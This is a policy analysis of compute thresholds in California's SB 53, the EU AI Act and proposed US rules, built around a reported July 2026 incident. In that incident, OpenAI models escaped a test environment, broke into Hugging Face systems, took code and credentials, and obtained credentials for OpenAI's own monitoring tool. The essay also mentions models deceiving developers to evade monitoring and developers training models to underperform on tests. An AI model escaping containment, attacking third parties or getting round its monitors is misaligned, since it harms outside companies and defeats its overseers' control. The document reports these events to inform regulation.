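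But the number of models covered is a poor measure of the compliance burden. Sacks argues that compliance costs would give well-funded companies an advantage because they can absorb them more easily than startups and independent developers. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that he had already warned in October that a bill drafted by Anthropic would harm startups. A lower threshold could add more models at Anthropic than at a small company and still cost the small company a larger share of its income. How many small companies it would affect depends on whether the law also has a revenue test, as most of California's requirements do.

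## The Hugging Face incident and California's review of its law

In July 2026, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model) left a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and within days Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but none of these incidents triggered it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

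It is tempting to blame the 10^26 threshold, but most of the evidence points to the law's definition of a reportable incident.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

A developer has to report to California's Office of Emergency Services only if one of its frontier models was involved in a "critical safety incident". OpenAI might have had no duty to report, either because the models were below 10^26 FLOP or because the harm was too small. Alternatively, the law might not have applied because OpenAI was still testing the models internally.

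#### Harm

The statute's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and three of them require serious harm. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The other two require a death or injury, either after a developer loses control of a frontier model or after someone accesses, alters or copies its weights without permission.

The July incident was the kind of event the law addresses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the catastrophic risks the law covers include serious cyberattacks by AI acting alone and models that evade human control. The models took private code and credentials, but there are no reports of injuries or of damage near the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

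The fourth part of the definition covers a frontier model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. A regulator could argue that this meets the definition, but would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and not merely got past its security.

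#### Training compute

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model in the July incident, and outside estimates are too rough to show whether either was above 10^26 FLOP, as they are even for the older GPT-4.5. If both were below it, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, however serious the harm.

Lawmakers excluded foundation models below the compute threshold as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Another change raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

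The clearest suggestion that compute mattered comes from the December post in which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家's summary, he said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's models, because McCandlish can't see other developers' figures and Anthropic wants a lower threshold.

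#### Internal use

Internal use is the least convincing of the three explanations, because SB 53 covers some unreleased models. Its duty to report incidents doesn't depend on release, and it requires summaries of risk from internal use (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). If a model above 10^26 FLOP escaped during testing and caused a death, its developer would have to report the incident.

A model partway through training is harder to classify, because it may not have used 10^26 operations yet. SB 53 already covers the developer at that point, but is less clear about when it starts to cover the model itself.

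#### What the state and Senator Wiener said

According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's position was that the hack didn't meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase is Pho's and could refer to compute, but it more naturally means how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his original draft, SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Pho, Wiener thinks replacing it with a narrower law was a mistake.

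SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, plus a requirement that training had cost more than $100 million. If the two OpenAI models were below 10^26 FLOP, the earlier bill would probably have missed them too. But SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. Developers would have had 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Wiener's preference for SB 1047 therefore doesn't support lowering the compute threshold.

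### OpenAI's request in August

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law. The company asked that it "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defines these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

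The July incident fits this definition, and a similar one would qualify even if nobody were hurt. However, the proposal would create a duty to monitor, and it is less clear which incidents a developer would then have to report to the state. None of the changes that Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe would alter the compute threshold, so a rule about "frontier models" in training would still not apply to the research model if it was below 10^26 FLOP.

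OpenAI said it wanted to raise standards across the industry, but it could also gain commercially. The company reported that stricter security for its own training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. The $500 million revenue test would protect the smallest companies only if lawmakers applied it to the new duties as well.

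### Whether EU rules applied

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Constantin reported that Europe's rules may not cover the research model, which carried out most of the activity in the July incident.

The most likely obstacle is that OpenAI hadn't released the model. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. But the Commission expects some providers to notify it before training begins, so it treats at least one duty as starting before release. A regulator could also argue that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer just testing.

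The compute threshold is less likely to rule out a duty to report in the EU than in California, because even OpenAI's older o1 and o3 were probably above the EU threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident might also have created such a duty if OpenAI was offering that model in the EU by July.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. It includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths, serious harm to health and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also mentions cyberattacks and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. Until 2 August, the Commission could not enforce any duties that OpenAI had in July.

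### California's November report

Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. The agency had to consider at least four ideas:

- placing independent auditors inside large developers' offices
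- having independent organisations verify developers' safety frameworks and reports
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of loss-of-control incidents

The last of these is the best official evidence of what Newsom thought had gone wrong. The new definition was to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". He didn't list the compute threshold, but he left the agency free to consider other changes.

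His wording also implies that SB 53 already covered the companies involved. The models involved may still have fallen outside the law, because a company needs only one model above 10^26 FLOP to be a frontier developer.

The agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November. The report recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor's list of the report's recommendations doesn't include new wording for the definition or a change to the 10^26 threshold.

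The agency also recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under its proposals, the state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

For models below the threshold, the baseline standards could matter more than the change in reporting. The governor's office says that "all AI companies" would have to follow them. If lawmakers take this literally, the standards would also apply to developers that have never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. But the office may mean only the companies that SB 53 already covers.

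#### How wide the new definition should be

The choice of definition would also affect how early the state learns of a problem. According to Constantin, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A second alert came on 27 June, and staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

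If California had required a report within 15 days of any escape from a test environment, the state would have learned of an escape by mid-June, several weeks before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's proposed definition might not have required a report that early, because it applies only when there is a threat to a third party's confidential information.

A wide definition could produce many reports, since the governor's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Officials would have to sort the serious ones from the rest. But SB 53 was meant to give governments evidence about AI risks before they wrote stricter rules, and in July the state had to rely on OpenAI's decision to go public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, argues that California must ensure that the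 government gets enough information about serious incidents.

#### Who can change the law

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The California Department of Technology reviews the compute threshold separately, and its first yearly recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Its public input form, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Lawmakers could therefore receive advice on incidents from one agency and on compute from another, and adopt only one.

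### Why the models' training compute matters

Adopting only one change might not make a similar incident reportable. The table shows whether OpenAI would have had to report the July incident under SB 53, depending on the models' compute and the definition in force.

| Training compute | Current definition | Definition including loss of control without injury |
|---|---|---|
| Both models below 10^26 FLOP | No | No |
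| At least one model above 10^26 FLOP | No, unless the deception clause applied | Yes |

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would probably have brought at least one of the models under the law. But under the current definition, OpenAI would still have had to report the incident only if the deception clause applied. Widening the definition without lowering the threshold would have made no difference if both models were below 10^26 FLOP.

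OpenAI could show which row is right by stating whether each model was above 10^26 FLOP, without publishing exact figures. If both were below, the incident would be much stronger evidence against the state threshold than any benchmark score, because models below it would have broken into a real company's systems. If the research model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold worked as intended, and the gap was in the definition of an incident.

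## Proposals to lower, raise or replace the thresholds

Anthropic wants American rules for frontier AI to start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the state threshold. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the European Commission, recommend raising the EU threshold tenfold, to 10^26. The two proposals differ partly because a threshold can serve two purposes. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators want to learn early about the newest models or to cover every model at a given level of capability. An early-warning threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to track a fixed level of capability should fall as training becomes more efficient.

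For four of the proposals, the table shows which models from earlier sections would be covered. It uses Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^25, large developers only | 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run | Developer's size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 to 3 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | At most 3.4 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Depends on DeepSeek's finances |
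| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | At most 4.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Depends on DeepSeek's finances |
| Kimi K3 | Probably 1.8 to 2.8 × 10^25 | Depends on Moonshot's finances | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Depends on Moonshot's finances |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.x | Perhaps 7 × 10^25 | Probably | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
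| Ergo | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

### Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP

On 4 June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal law that would require reporting and audits for frontier developers. It would also override certain state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal: Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Six days later, as part of a broader proposal, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

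Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, report on their risks every six months, engage an independent evaluator and protect their models from theft.

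The proposal would make the most difference for models between the EU and state thresholds. It would cover the Claude Opus 4 models if Vladimir Nesov's guess of 7 × 10^25 FLOP is right, and any new Meta model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K3 is probably in this range too, but the proposal would cover it only if Moonshot met one of the financial tests.

DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would still be exempt, and so would R1. Of the ten models with direct estimates below 10^25 FLOP, only DeepSeek's V4 Pro could actually exceed that figure.

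Lawmakers would need a threshold of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover V3. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, compared with 33 above 10^25. If the number grows by the same factor with each tenfold drop in the threshold, there were about 60 models above 3 × 10^24 and 100 above 10^24. Many would have been older and weaker than V3, such as Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues mention the remedy of applying a lower threshold only to models developed after a certain date. But a threshold low enough to cover V3 in 2024 would soon miss equally capable models, because the compute needed to train them keeps falling.

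Anthropic's proposal would reach some small models indirectly. A covered developer's risk reports would have to discuss all the models it serves externally, so OpenAI couldn't leave out its mini models just because they took less than 10^25 FLOP. Covered developers would also watch for unauthorised distillation of their models, and the government would set up channels for reporting it. Officials could then learn that someone was cheaply training a model on Claude's answers, though the proposal wouldn't put any duties on that person or company.

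Anthropic's proposal, written a month before the Hugging Face incident, largely adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. So even if both OpenAI models had been above the threshold, the company would probably not have had to report the break-in under the proposal.

### David Sacks's objection about small companies

On 30 November 2026, Sacks argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would impose costs that small companies and independent developers could absorb less easily than richer companies. Leading models use about 100 times that much compute, he said, so the rules would also cover less capable ones. EconoTimes reported the remarks as a response to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for federal legislation.

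Sacks would be right about a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with no other condition. At V3's average speed per chip and DeepSeek's assumed rental price, a run of that size costs:

10^25 ÷ (3.3 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 8.4 million chip-hours

8.4 million × $2 ≈ $17 million

The financial tests in Anthropic's June proposal address most of the objection. Many startups can raise $17 million, but very few spend $1 billion a year on research or earn $500 million from AI, and no independent developer does. EconoTimes' report of the remarks doesn't mention the tests.

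Companies just above the financial limits would still have a reason to complain. A developer whose AI revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million would take on all the duties at once, and would find an independent evaluator harder to afford than OpenAI would. Congress could also adopt the compute threshold without the financial tests. The EU has no such tests for its systemic-risk class, so Sacks's complaint fits European law better. Mistral, a French developer much smaller than OpenAI, has two models on Epoch AI's list of 33, and its size does not exempt it from the class.

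His point about less capable models is correct, but the proposal limits the burden on developers. A developer would need to publish a system card, which documents a model's capabilities and tests, only if a covered model is materially more capable than its earlier ones in a category of catastrophic risk or has much weaker safeguards. Routine releases of weaker models would not need a new card.

The financial tests create their own gap. A company below both limits could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and have none of these duties. The number of such companies will grow as developers become more efficient.

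### Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP

The advice to raise the EU threshold originated in a study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in early October 2025 according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The Commission paid for the study but did not adopt its conclusions, and a notice at the front states that they are not the Commission's position.

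Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that 10^25 FLOP "would capture too many models", including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission has too few staff to examine them all properly. They would review the threshold twice a year. If a model below the threshold looked dangerous, they would rather have the Commission designate that model than lower the threshold.

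#### The Commission's position

As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not changed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by early December 2026. The official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has that figure. The article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given capability then takes fewer operations. More efficient hardware could justify raising it, because operations become cheaper and more developers pass any fixed number.

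In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

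#### How many models a fixed threshold would cover

The experts are worried because the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is forecast to grow quickly. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, up from the 33 that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2025. That is an average of 20 to 78 new models a year. If each needs a careful review, even 20 a year would use up all the capacity that Erben and colleagues envision.

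Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would reduce the number of covered models by only a little more than half, according to Kumar and Manning, who expect 45 to 148 models above that level by the same date. Epoch AI's median forecast for the start of 2030 is 235 models above 10^26, with 61 if investment in training stalls and 528 if it booms. A regulator that raised the threshold in 2026 to keep its workload manageable would have to raise it again within a few years.

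These forecasts may be too high. Epoch AI's median assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and both forecasts date from spring 2025, before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If other developers have also turned to better methods and reinforcement learning, fewer models will cross the threshold than forecast. Erben and colleagues' own forecast was highly uncertain, with estimates of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP ranging from 25 to 2,007 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

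#### What the EU would stop covering

On Epoch AI's central estimates, only two of the 33 listed models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were raised to that level, the other 31, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, would lose the presumption of systemic risk. Few people would now object to that for GPT-4o, but the 31 also include Kimi K3 and most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold would therefore miss several of the most advanced models, which it is meant to identify.

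Erben and colleagues named two developments that could defeat their approach. In one, developers keep the same base model and improve it through later training with little extra compute, which would make compute thresholds useless for prevention. They saw no sign of this in 2025, although DeepSeek had already turned V3 into R1 with at most 3% more compute. In the other, algorithms improve faster than training runs grow, which would require a lower threshold. The Claude figures are evidence of this, at least for one leading developer. Erben and colleagues' case for 10^26 was reasonable when they made it but is now much weaker.

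### A threshold relative to the largest training run

Lawmakers could replace the fixed thresholds with a relative one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Erben and colleagues discuss this as one option, and Kumar and Manning forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number would stay stable because the threshold rises as the largest training runs grow.

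When DeepSeek released V3 in the winter of 2024–25, the largest training run with reliable published figures was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 3.8 × 10^24, and V3 would have fallen about 13% below it. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26. The threshold would have risen twelvefold to 4.6 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B, previously the largest model covered, would no longer have been covered even though it was no safer than before.

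The rule also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. If the largest run is Grok 4's, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models is above it. The same estimate would put them below the threshold if Sacks is right that leading models take about 10^27, because the threshold would then be 10^26. Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company might publicise one enormous run to exempt its other models. Basing the threshold on the trend across many large runs would make this harder and smooth out jumps like Grok-3's.

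A relative threshold can't keep covering a dangerous capability once it becomes cheap. Suppose the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold. Then a model just at the threshold has an equal a year later that is below the new threshold by a factor of:

4.6 × 3 ≈ 14

Exempting smaller models that match a larger model's capability is acceptable if the threshold's purpose is early warning, since regulators will already have studied the capability in the larger model. But if the capability is writing cyberattacks, many more developers can have it by the time smaller models do, and none of them has to report anything.

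### Testing capabilities directly

Regulators could measure capability directly instead of using compute as a proxy. Anthropic's framework suggests that this "may make sense" later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The EU Act already defines its systemic-risk class by capability and uses compute only to presume that a model belongs to it. However, the Commission has no official capability test with a cutoff score.

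A test of general ability would have covered most of the capable models that fall below compute thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on all six benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison, and gpt-oss-120b beat o1 on four of six benchmarks. A rule covering any model that performs as well as one trained above the EU threshold would have included both.

Setting the score is harder. Opus 4.6 would have fallen one point short of a legal threshold of 1,000 on CAISI's ability scale, a gap far smaller than the differences between testers' scores. On one software-repair test, CAISI's score for R1 was about half of DeepSeek's own score for the model. Developers would argue over the instructions, the number of attempts and the surrounding software, and each choice could decide whether a company had legal duties.

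A developer could also train its model to do badly on the official tests. Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write attacks, which was a sensible precaution, but users of an open-weight model can try to restore such skills by fine-tuning. OpenAI tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b that it had made harmful, a method better suited to open-weight models. That copy stayed below the company's "High" level, so a test for dangerous skills might have exempted gpt-oss-120b even though a test of general ability would have covered it.

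The main reason not to rely on capability tests alone is that regulators can't test a model until it exists, whereas a company can estimate a training run's compute before it starts. Testing every new model on Hugging Face is also impossible, so a capability rule needs an easy way to choose which ones to test, and compute is an obvious one.

### Rules based on the developer's size or spending

Lawmakers could also drop the compute condition from Anthropic's proposal and regulate any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research or earns more than $500 million from AI. The duties would then apply to all of that company's models, regardless of size.

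This is the only approach in the table that clearly covers gpt-oss-120b. It would also settle the status of Amazon's Ergo, whose training compute nobody outside the company can estimate. OpenAI would gain nothing by training a model with slightly less compute, and regulators wouldn't have to decide whether to count synthetic data. Accountants already audit the finances of large listed companies, whereas no regulator has had an independent technical way to check compute.

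A rule based on company size might have missed DeepSeek, whose model led people to doubt compute thresholds. The rental cost of V3's final training run was $5.6 million, less than 1% of the proposed spending limit. DeepSeek's total spending was far higher, but the company is private and no reliable figure is known. The rule would certainly miss a small company that reproduced DeepSeek's methods.

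The definition of revenue matters too. SK Telecom, which trained A.X K2 with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, earns billions of dollars from its phone business. California's revenue test counts all the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates, so SK Telecom would meet it. Anthropic's proposed test would count only revenue from AI, which is fairer to a phone company with one modest model, but officials would have to decide how much of Google's advertising revenue comes from AI. Anthropic's scope provisions also have no rule on affiliates, so a large group might argue that a separate subsidiary was too small to count.

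### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that they sort models imperfectly. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the most suitable metric available for choosing which models deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can learn it early, and outsiders can verify it. They want to use it as a first filter, followed by evaluations to decide what safety measures a model needs. Such a filter can tolerate some errors, because if it flags a harmless model, the evaluation shows that and the developer has lost some time. Heim later worked on the study that recommended a 10^26 FLOP threshold for the EU.

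Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that the thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. At the time, Hooker led research at Cohere, a language model developer with a commercial interest in lighter rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes a similar case, arguing that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk.

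The evidence since 2024 supports much of Hooker's case. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Models don't change noticeably at 10^25 FLOP either, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is about as good as V4 Pro and used less than half the compute. Reasoning models may further weaken the link between compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, if reasoning training stays as productive at larger scales, a developer could far exceed the capabilities a threshold was meant to catch while using a fraction of its compute.

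But Mertens and colleagues found that compute still explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and the tested models below the EU threshold were six to eight months behind the best closed ones. A filter at 10^25 FLOP still works fairly well for early warning, but one at 10^26 doesn't, because Anthropic has trained frontier models below it. Heim and Koessler's defence allows for a few misses among lesser models, but a filter that misses some of the most advanced ones is inadequate for early warning.

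Their defence also depends on someone examining the models that the filter misses. The EU can designate such models but isn't known to have done so, and California has no equivalent power. CAISI has done some of this work by testing V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whatever their training compute. It found that GLM-5.2 would help to build browser attacks, which is the kind of result that a second stage of evaluation should produce. By then Z.ai had already published the weights, so it could not recall the copies.
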